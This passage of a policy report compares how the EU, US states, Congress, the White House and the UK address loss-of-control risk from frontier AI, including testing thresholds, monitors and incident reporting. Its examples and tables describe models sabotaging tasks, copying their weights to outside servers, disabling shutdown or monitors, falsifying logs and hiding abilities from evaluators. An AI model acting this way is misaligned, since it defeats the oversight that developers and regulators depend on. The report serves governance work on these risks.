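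Developers would need to revise the draft before using it. METR warns that it may not fully comply with the code, and does not believe that it is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, both of which the code requires. The sabotage tier also includes no number, although tiers are supposed to be measurable. A company whose models have already passed the eight-hour mark would need a higher tier.

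### An example: a model near the autonomy threshold

The company and its figures are imaginary. Its earlier models passed METR's eight-hour mark, so its framework now has a tier for models that succeed half the time on projects that take an expert 40 hours. The company has chosen a safety margin of ten percentage points, so it treats the tier as reached when a model succeeds 40 percent of the time.

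Its testers give a new model 40 such projects, and it completes 17, or 42.5 percent. This is below the nominal threshold. But with so few projects, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 29 to 58 percent, so the true rate could easily exceed 50 percent. Because of the margin, the company has to treat the tier as reached. An outside evaluator then gives the model better tools, and it completes 19 projects, or 47.5 percent.

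The company now needs the safeguards for that tier. It gives only a test team access to the model, cuts the model's permissions and builds a monitor to catch sabotage. To test the monitor, engineers instruct the model to sabotage its work in 200 trials. The monitor misses six attempts, or 3 percent. The framework allows at most 1 percent, so the company does not release the model.

After the engineers have improved the monitor, 200 trials without a miss would not be enough. When a test produces no failures, the upper 95 percent limit on the true failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, which is 1.5 percent for 200 trials and 1 percent for 300. The engineers run 300 trials and the monitor catches every attempt. The result holds only for the kinds of sabotage they thought to try.

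The company repeats the full assessment, and the outside organisation and the board approve the safety case. The company then releases the model on its own servers without publishing the weights. In the Model Report, it writes that the justification would fail if the model could rent computers. Six weeks later, the product team wants to add a feature that lets the model do this. The company has to complete a new assessment and update the report before offering the feature to customers.

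With a margin of five points, only the outside evaluator's result would have reached the tier. Without a margin, neither result would have reached it, and the company could have released the model without any of these extra safeguards.

### The code's legal standing and its signatories

Independent experts prepared the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Once a European harmonised standard exists, it will have a stronger effect, because the law presumes that a company following such a standard complies with the duties it covers. Companies that use neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

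The Commission's list had 28 full signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Alibaba, two well-known publishers of open-weight models, were not on the list.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of the code's reach because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models present systemic risk. Many of the smaller signatories have therefore taken on no duties about loss of control.

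### What the Commission can do

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can now demand documents and information under Article 91. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a 2026 Commission regulation confirms that the Commission can request access to source code. The regulation sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

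Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider's side and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

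The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so an alarming Model Report is not enough. A request to restrict or recall a model only has to be necessary and appropriate, which the article requires of every request. The Commission can also negotiate with a provider and make binding any measures the provider offers to take.

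The powers are weaker for models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that the rules apply to some internal uses, such as processes essential to providing a service to outsiders. Lawyers disagree about whether an exemption for research covers models in testing.

Staffing is another limit. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is too few to repeat every developer's tests, so the Commission will depend heavily on what developers report about themselves.

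### Developers set their own acceptable level of risk

The most serious criticism of the code is that it lets the company that profits from a release decide how much risk is acceptable. The code's defenders can reply that no regulator yet knows where the limits should be, and that developers can revise their own tiers faster than legislators can amend a law. Signatories must also justify their tiers to the AI Office. If the justification is poor, the Commission can argue that the company has breached Article 55, even if the company followed its own framework.

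This reply addresses the shortage of expertise but not developers' incentive to loosen their own limits, which is strongest when a valuable model is about to reach one. A government could reduce the problem by setting a minimum standard itself, such as requiring every developer to apply its strictest safeguards to any model that can get its own weights out of a secured network.

Signatories have to log and explain each change to their frameworks, so a loosened limit should be visible from one version to the next. If a company raises a threshold from 40 hours to 80 hours one month before a release, the AI Office should ask for the evidence behind the change. It should also be suspicious of a top tier so extreme that no foreseeable model would reach it, or of a safety margin that the company calls "substantial" without giving a number. Signatories must also estimate when a model will pass the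 highest tier their models have already reached. If the estimated date gets later with every version while test scores keep rising, that suggests the company is moving the tier.

### Signing is optional

A company can decline to sign the code, but Article 55 still binds it, and it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing also has a legal advantage because the Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. It is therefore misleading to call the EU's approach voluntary, although a breach of the code is not automatically a breach of the law.

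In practice, non-signatories' documents are harder to compare. A company could classify control problems as "reliability" problems, or define loss of control as permanent escape, which no safe test could observe. An official can check for this by looking for separate evidence that people can direct, modify and shut down the model.

Signatories can skip outside evaluation and some other steps if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, if the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks or create materially different risk scenarios. A company that relies on this exemption for a model it advertises as a large advance in autonomy has probably misdescribed the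 model, either in its advertising or in its claim to the exemption.

### Nobody can measure the risk well yet

The code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, but even the best current evaluations for loss of control are poor. Good tests also take a lot of work. Having one expert attempt each of the 40 projects in the example would take 1,600 hours, just to measure how long the projects take a person. A developer could follow every step in the code and still learn little about whether its model would resist control outside a test.

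The drafters anticipated some of this and included safety margins, open-ended testing and monitoring after release to allow for what evaluations miss. A signatory must also revise its Model Report if new findings undermine its tests. The legal duty gives companies a reason to pay for better tests. These are good reasons to keep the duty while the science improves, but they do not make the results more accurate in the meantime, and developers can only guess how large a safety margin should be when nobody knows the test's error.

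Weak measurement is fairly easy to spot in a Model Report. The company may give scores without explaining how hard its testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or call the risk "unlikely" without linking that word to any result. It may also test what the model can do but not what it tends to do, which the code's "and/or" wording arguably permits. The random samples are worth checking for signs that the model treated the situation as a possible test. If it did, the AI Office has grounds to ask for evidence beyond the model's good behaviour in those samples.

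## Relying on disclosure and voluntary commitments: the United States

No federal law in the United States requires developers to assess whether people could lose control of their models. The White House relies on voluntary commitments, while a few states require the largest developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Neither the latest White House accord nor California's law allows officials to block the release of a dangerous model.

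### Federal policy since 2023

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed loss of control more directly than later federal policies have. It required companies to tell the government when they were training very powerful models, how they protected the weights, and how the models did in safety tests. One danger that could bring a model under the order was "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies also had to report the results of any self-replication tests they had run, but they could still release a model that did badly in safety tests.

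Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duty ended with it. The White House called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The White House published the new administration's priorities that July in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan treats control mainly as a research problem. It recommends a programme on AI control and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems. The plan also calls for the government to test frontier models for risks, chiefly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but it does not include loss of control among them.

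The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for much of this testing. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He did not list loss of control, which is hard to count as "demonstrable" because nobody can safely demonstrate a permanent escape. CAISI could still test for self-replication under this wording, because researchers have demonstrated parts of it. IFP, a US think tank, wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly.

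Another executive order, in June 2026, led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies in August but kept the text private. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in a coalition letter the following month. The group describes a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models, and asks the president to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). Secrecy may be sensible for the details of tests that developers could train models to pass, but it is harder to justify for the list of risks. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell whether federal reviewers look for loss of control at all.

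The administration's proposals for legislation do not fill the gap. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists support for creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce among the topics of the administration's March 2026 legislative framework, but does not list loss of control.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which have signed the EU's code of practice, did not sign the accord.

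Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the controls work. An independent board committee receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks to monitor, the same examples that Lutnick gave CAISI.

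Mascellino's account does not mention loss of control by name. The nearest commitment is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which Mascellino connects to incidents Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed over the summer. The wording suits a control incident in which a model breaks into somebody else's computer, and would cover an agent that installs a copy of itself there. It fits poorly if a model disables its own shutdown script or hides an ability from its evaluators, because the model can do either without accessing a system it was not supposed to use. The promise to monitor alignment might cover those cases, depending on what each company decides to look for.

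The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on the following:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

The statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* repeats the concern about models that access systems "in unexpected ways". These deadlines are an improvement, since outsiders can at least check whether each company has hired an auditor. But as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December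 31. The minimum standards are also internal, so one company might require a tested shutdown mechanism and another only a policy about shutdown.

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) describes the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories left open the possibility that a later law would include their commitments, but for now a company that abandons them faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

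### When a loss of control counts in California

In September 2025, California passed Senate Bill 53, the country's first law on the safety of frontier models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The legislature lists loss of control among its reasons for acting, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Two definitions determine how the law addresses this risk.

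Developers must plan for "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

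Evasion therefore meets the definition only if the developer can also foresee enormous harm from it. A fall in the developer's share price does not count towards the billion-dollar threshold. The definition also does not suit passive loss of control, which need not involve evasion or a single, distinct incident.

"Critical safety incident" determines what developers must report. The law counts four kinds of event:

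- someone or something gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- "loss of control of a frontier model" causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception.

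Only the last kind can occur before anyone suffers harm. The table applies the definitions to some invented cases.

| Event | Critical safety incident? |
|---|---|
| A model copies its weights to a rented server and runs there for a month, without hurting anyone | Not unless it deceived its developer and so showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| An agent breaks out of a cybersecurity test and does $20 million of damage to a hospital's computers, but no patient suffers | Same answer |
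| The same break-in delays an operation and injures one patient | Probably, if this was a "loss of control" |
| In ordinary use, a model falsifies its logs to hide that it has disabled a safeguard | Yes, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model does the same in a test of whether it will falsify logs | No |
| A model evades its developer's control and does $1.2 billion of property damage in one incident | Yes |

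An injury threshold is an odd choice for a government worried about self-replication. A model copy that runs unnoticed for a month is a much better warning of a permanent escape than an accident that breaks someone's wrist, but the law covers the accident more easily. By comparison, the EU's code requires signatories to report a model's self-exfiltration whether or not it injures anyone.

The law also does not define loss of control. A company could use the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that it had not lost control of a model it shut down the same day, even if the model had injured someone. A regulator could reply that the ordinary meaning is broader. A drafter could avoid this dispute by adding a fifth kind of incident that does not require injury, such as a model running on a computer its developer did not authorise.

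New York's legislature approved a similar measure, the original RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have counted the "escape" of a model's weights, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request, as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators later agreed on changes that brought the act closer to California's law.

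### What developers must do in California

SB 53 puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, how they use outside assessors and how they secure unreleased weights. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

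One required topic is risk from internal use, including from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. These provisions are among the law's best for addressing loss of control, because staff use new models before anyone else, and they are clearer than the EU's rules on internal use.

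When a large developer releases a new model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments and says how far outsiders took part in them. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must describe the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the originals for five years. Incident reports go to the state rather than the public. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary of these reports, which may not tell readers much if only a few companies have incidents to report.

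Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, publish basic information about their models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause that sets the law's civil penalties mentions only large developers. A company with $300 million in revenue could train one of the world's most capable models and fail to report that the model had injured someone, without facing a fine under that clause. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against relying on company size for a similar reason.

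California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005 percent of revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million. California would need to find many violations before fines could influence the release of a valuable model, or else rely on bad publicity.

The new rules give some protection to employees who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who sees an agent evade its monitor would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

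### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 and, like California's SB 53, focus on large frontier developers. New York uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and has opened a register for the companies it covers. These companies will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents faster than California requires. Both states allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, but New York allows up to $3 million for later ones.

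Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California only requires a company to describe its use of outside assessors, so a company could comply by describing very little.

An audit is most useful when the framework makes commitments specific enough to check. If a company promises to monitor all agents that have access to its own model weights, an auditor can sample the agents and count how many had a working monitor. If the company promises only "appropriate oversight", the auditor can do little more than confirm that some oversight took place. The first audits will also come late for such a fast-moving technology. Palisade Research's replication tests showed how far models can advance in nine months, and the Illinois audits will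 not begin until well over a year after the governor signed the law.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), observes that modest state bills that mirror industry practice have become law while stricter ones have failed. The clearest example is California, where the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 before SB 53 became law (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 contains neither requirement.

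### Proposals in Congress

Several proposals would give the federal government a larger role, although Congress has not passed any of them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a Department of Energy testing programme that developers would have to take part in before releasing an advanced system. The department would assess the likelihood of outcomes including loss of control. It would also develop "containment protocols" and propose options for government oversight, including nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely to arise, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

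The bill's definition of loss of control is too broad, as the example of the tax chatbot that writes a poem shows. But the full wording, which Stix and colleagues reproduce, contains narrower clauses that would work well alone. One covers a system that alters its safety constraints without authorisation, and another covers a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". Testers could check for both. The Energy Department's national laboratories would bring experience with secure facilities and classified information, but they too would have to allow for models that recognise when they are being tested.

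Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a different approach in July 2026. Their bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53, 50 people and $1 billion. It would require large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents and catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day violation could cost $90 million, compared with $1 million under California's law.

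The bill would also require the very largest developers to hire an independent, government-licensed verification organisation. Rep. Trahan's office says in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) that this organisation would judge whether the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This is a more demanding test than whether the company followed its own plan, because the organisation could find that a company had done so and was still taking too much risk. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, mentions its emergency authority but describes the bill as mainly a way to make developers' activities visible.

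*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, from November 2026, comes closest to treating dangerous models like dangerous materials. This short policy proposal names no author or sponsor, so its support in Congress is unclear from the text. Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to jointly develop and publish a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. Government examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities.

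The proposal borrows its scale from nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. The comparison helps in deciding who should set the levels, but is less helpful in deciding where each level should begin. Officials can weigh nuclear material, and they usually know what disease a pathogen causes. For loss of control, they would first have to decide what to measure. One level might begin when a model can copy itself to a poorly protected computer, and a higher one when it can get its own weights out of a secured network. Evaluators can test these abilities, but levels based on them would miss a model with little skill at replication and a strong tendency to deceive its overseers.

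The six-month deadline also looks optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an OpenAI proposal, objects that neither the metrics for loss of control and recursive self-improvement nor a system of certified assessors exists yet. In June, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) had called for a federal framework, citing concerns about autonomy and alignment and early signs of recursive self-improvement. The institute expects the necessary methods to take years to build. A government could publish a provisional scale much sooner if it also had the power to revise the levels as tests improved.

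### The case for disclosure

The lack of metrics is a good reason to begin with disclosure, because a legislature can require companies to report what they measure before anyone knows where to set a limit. California's legislators also found that companies' voluntary reports were too inconsistent to protect the public. Companies that publish in similar detail are easier to compare, and a company with an unusually weak safeguard may have to explain it to customers, insurers and journalists.

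SB 53 also makes developers' safety commitments enforceable. Before 2026, a developer could announce a safety framework and quietly ignore it. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. This may give the voluntary White House Accord some legal force, because a company that falsely announced that an auditor had approved its controls against escape could violate California law.

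Making promises legally binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a company commits not to release any model that gets its own weights out of a secured network in more than 1 percent of trials. If a new model succeeds in 3 percent, the company must delay the release, or change the framework and publish a justification. A competitor that has promised only to "take the risk of exfiltration into account" can release a model with the same result without breaking its commitment. A minimum list of measurable commitments would reduce this advantage while leaving companies free to set stricter limits.

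### Why disclosure may not stop a dangerous model

SB 53 does not set a maximum acceptable risk, so a developer could accurately report that its model sometimes resists shutdown, explain why it accepts the risk, and release the model. The state could sue a developer that broke a promise or made a false statement, but this one would have done neither. Courts may also act under other laws, but usually after something has gone wrong. California has asked a court to do so in its November 2026 suit against OpenAI.

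Disclosure could plausibly stop such a release through public pressure when the danger is easy to understand and the company has competitors with safer products. This is less plausible when the company considers itself in a race, or when the danger arises inside the company before customers have a product to refuse. A quarterly report on internal use might also reach the state weeks after a model had copied itself to an outside server.

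ARI (2026) argues for binding standards in its August blueprint. The federal government would set these with industry and independent experts, and government examiners would check that developers meet them. Private verifiers would assist later, once their market was strong enough to resist capture by the companies they check. This order matters because a developer can choose a lenient private auditor but not its government examiner. Government examiners may still come to depend on the company's cooperation or hope to work there.

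The lack of good metrics is a strong objection to fixed limits on risk, but it matters much less for basic precautions. A government can restrict agents' access to the internet and to model weights, or require a tested shutdown mechanism, without knowing how likely an escape is.

### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Congress can therefore replace state AI rules with national ones, or remove them without replacing them. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order. In December 2025 Trump instead ordered the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation to pre-empt state laws that conflict with its policy of minimal regulation. The White House presented the order as a way to check "onerous and excessive"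 state laws until a national standard exists.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers should not have to follow different rules in each state. A national rule makes sense because a model released in one state is available in all of them, and an escaped copy would not be confined to one state. The cost of complying with several laws is a weaker argument here than in other fields, at least so far, because the state laws are similar. CSIS finds that the same four measures for frontier developers, including a safety framework, appear in both US and foreign legislation.

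Opponents worry about losing the only binding rules before Congress has agreed on better ones. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that loss of control, like cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, is clearly connected to national security and could become a federal responsibility. It argues that states should keep their full authority until a strong federal framework is in operation, and should continue to regulate other subjects afterwards. It also opposes letting compliance with federal rules protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

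The scope of pre-emption matters as much as its timing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* examines the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would have stopped states from regulating the development of models but let them regulate deployment. A model can escape during training or internal testing, before deployment. California's rules on internal use would have been among the most exposed to pre-emption. The FRONTIER Act instead limits pre-emption to three specific functions.

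SB 53 does not apply where Congress pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The contract exception could matter more as the armed forces use more AI. In May 2026, eight companies agreed to put their systems on the military's classified networks, where state officials would have little chance of inspecting them even without the exception.

California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. The federal standard can be non-binding guidance, but a developer that chooses this route violates state law if it then fails to follow the guidance. Congress could prevent a gap between state and federal duties by delaying pre-emption of each state duty until the federal duty that replaces it is in force.

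## Relying on a government testing institute: the United Kingdom

The British government employs more than a hundred technical experts at its AI Security Institute (AISI) to study advanced AI, but Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. AISI often tests models before their public release. If it finds that a model is hard to control, it can tell the developer and ministers. Neither has a legal duty to act on the warning, and ministers lack a general power to halt the release.

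### Expertise before law

This approach assumes that officials cannot write good rules for systems they do not understand. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness described a plan to first build technical capability in the public sector, then regulate quickly where things go wrong and keep adapting the rules. In a January 2026 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the government argued that a country without a shared scientific understanding of AI could underreact to threats or restrict innovation too much.

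In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) recounts that Parliament passed laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833, he writes, the state created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. His example shows that laws need experts to enforce them, but the 1833 act also gave inspectors powers that AISI lacks, to enter the mills and punish offenders.

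Regulating "where things are going wrong" amounts to waiting for harm, although the government funds research in the meantime. Waiting works tolerably well when chatbots give bad advice, but less well when the harm is irreversible.

### What AISI tests and how it gets access

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to evaluate advanced AI systems, do safety research and share information with companies and other governments. Its founding plan listed loss of control as a subject and mentioned tests of whether a model could deceive its operators, replicate itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

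Some of AISI's tests measure what a model can do by itself, such as the replication tasks in RepliBench or long cyberattacks. Others look at how a model behaves when it has a chance to misbehave, and whether monitors would notice. AISI has also begun tracking how much AI companies use AI to build their next models. Faster progress is one reason this matters for control. AISI's *Technical primer* gives another: the more of the research AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. It also says that progress might slow down.

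AISI gets access to unreleased models by agreement with their developers. But Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given the institute access before release, despite agreeing to do so at the Bletchley summit. The MPs wanted the next government to name those developers. Westminster Brief reports that in May 2026 a minister told the House of Commons that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including with Anthropic over Mythos.

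That is progress, and it took no legislation. But "engaged" could mean anything from a single briefing to several weeks of testing. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can also decide which version of the model the testers get, how long they have it and what tools they can use.

AISI can download open-weight models without asking anyone, but only after release, when it is too late to recall them.

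### When a test goes badly

Ideally, the developer fixes the fault. Its engineers can start work the day AISI reports a problem, much sooner than a regulator could complete a formal procedure. The government said in January that its work with companies had made AI models more secure. This is its own assessment, and it does not show how often companies declined to make changes.

The arrangement is weakest when the two sides disagree. Suppose AISI finds that a new model disables its monitor in 2 percent of long tasks, while the developer finds a rate of 0.2 percent in its own tests and considers that acceptable. AISI can explain why it thinks its tests are more realistic and brief ministers, who can call the company. If the company still wants to release the model, nobody can point to a threshold or threaten a penalty. Narayan made a non-binding request to developers in October: "if you cannot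 adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

AISI can also publish its findings, which may embarrass a company into acting. But it has some reason to be tactful if it hopes to test the company's next model too.

### The promised frontier AI bill

The governing Labour Party promised more than this in its 2024 election manifesto, which committed it to binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out its plans for legislation, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation but listed no bill.

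Two years later, Parliament was still asking where it was. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one member complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety". The speaker put this down to a fear of impeding growth. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the pressure increased:

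- On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The letter appears as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).
- Members of the Lords called for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch", to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports.
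- The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for an AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it.

In October, the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Narayan promised that month to "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves open whether a frontier AI bill is necessary.

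### The cybersecurity bill as a substitute

The government has instead turned to a bill already before Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the wider rules around it, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI. It names "AI loss of control risk", which it describes as autonomous systems evading human oversight. This description covers control incidents as well as loss of control in the stricter sense. The government also plans to examine how operators could report near misses, and AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working on how to respond when AI agents cause an incident.

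Ministers tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would set the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises what appears to be the same amendment, reading it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), which described the bill as still in progress four days later.

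If Smith is right about the scope, the bill could give AISI's testers something close to a legal right of access, though using it against a company with no British office would still be difficult. A cybersecurity law is also an awkward fit for loss-of-control risks. It suits cases like an agent breaking into a hospital's computers, but it could miss an earlier and more useful warning sign, such as a model hiding an ability from its evaluators in California, because that model may never touch a British network.

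### Ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

The fullest criticism of the British approach is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November as House of Commons paper HC 689. The committee has members from three parties and a Labour chair, Liam Byrne. On 13 October, five weeks before the report appeared, it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard from AISI and government officials last, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

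The MPs admire AISI and want to protect its staff and its working relationship with companies, but they complain that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

The committee recommends closing ten gaps. Leaving aside the definition of acceptable risk, the table covers the eight that bear most directly on loss of control. This report adds the last two columns, which connect each gap to loss of control and to other governments' rules.

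| Gap the committee found | Why it matters for loss of control | Nearest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No statutory access to models | A developer can withhold the version that behaves worst | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and request source code |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Outsiders cannot tell how hard the developer's testers tried | Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 |
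| Too few controls on internal use, training and containment | Staff run new models first, and agents have escaped during tests | Signatories of the EU code must make risks acceptable before internal use |
| No safety evidence before release | The government has to discover the danger for itself | Signatories of the EU code normally give the AI Office a Model Report by release |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Contained incidents are the best available warnings | The EU code and California's law both require reports |
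| No power to restrict or halt deployment | AISI's worst finding has no legal consequence | The Commission can request a restriction or recall, and fine a refusal |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can switch off a published model everywhere | EU duties apply before release, but a recall cannot reach downloaded copies |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employees may be the first to see a model evade its monitor | California protects staff who work on critical safety risks |

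The tenth gap, on liability and redress, matters less here because compensation presupposes that somebody is still in a position to pay it.

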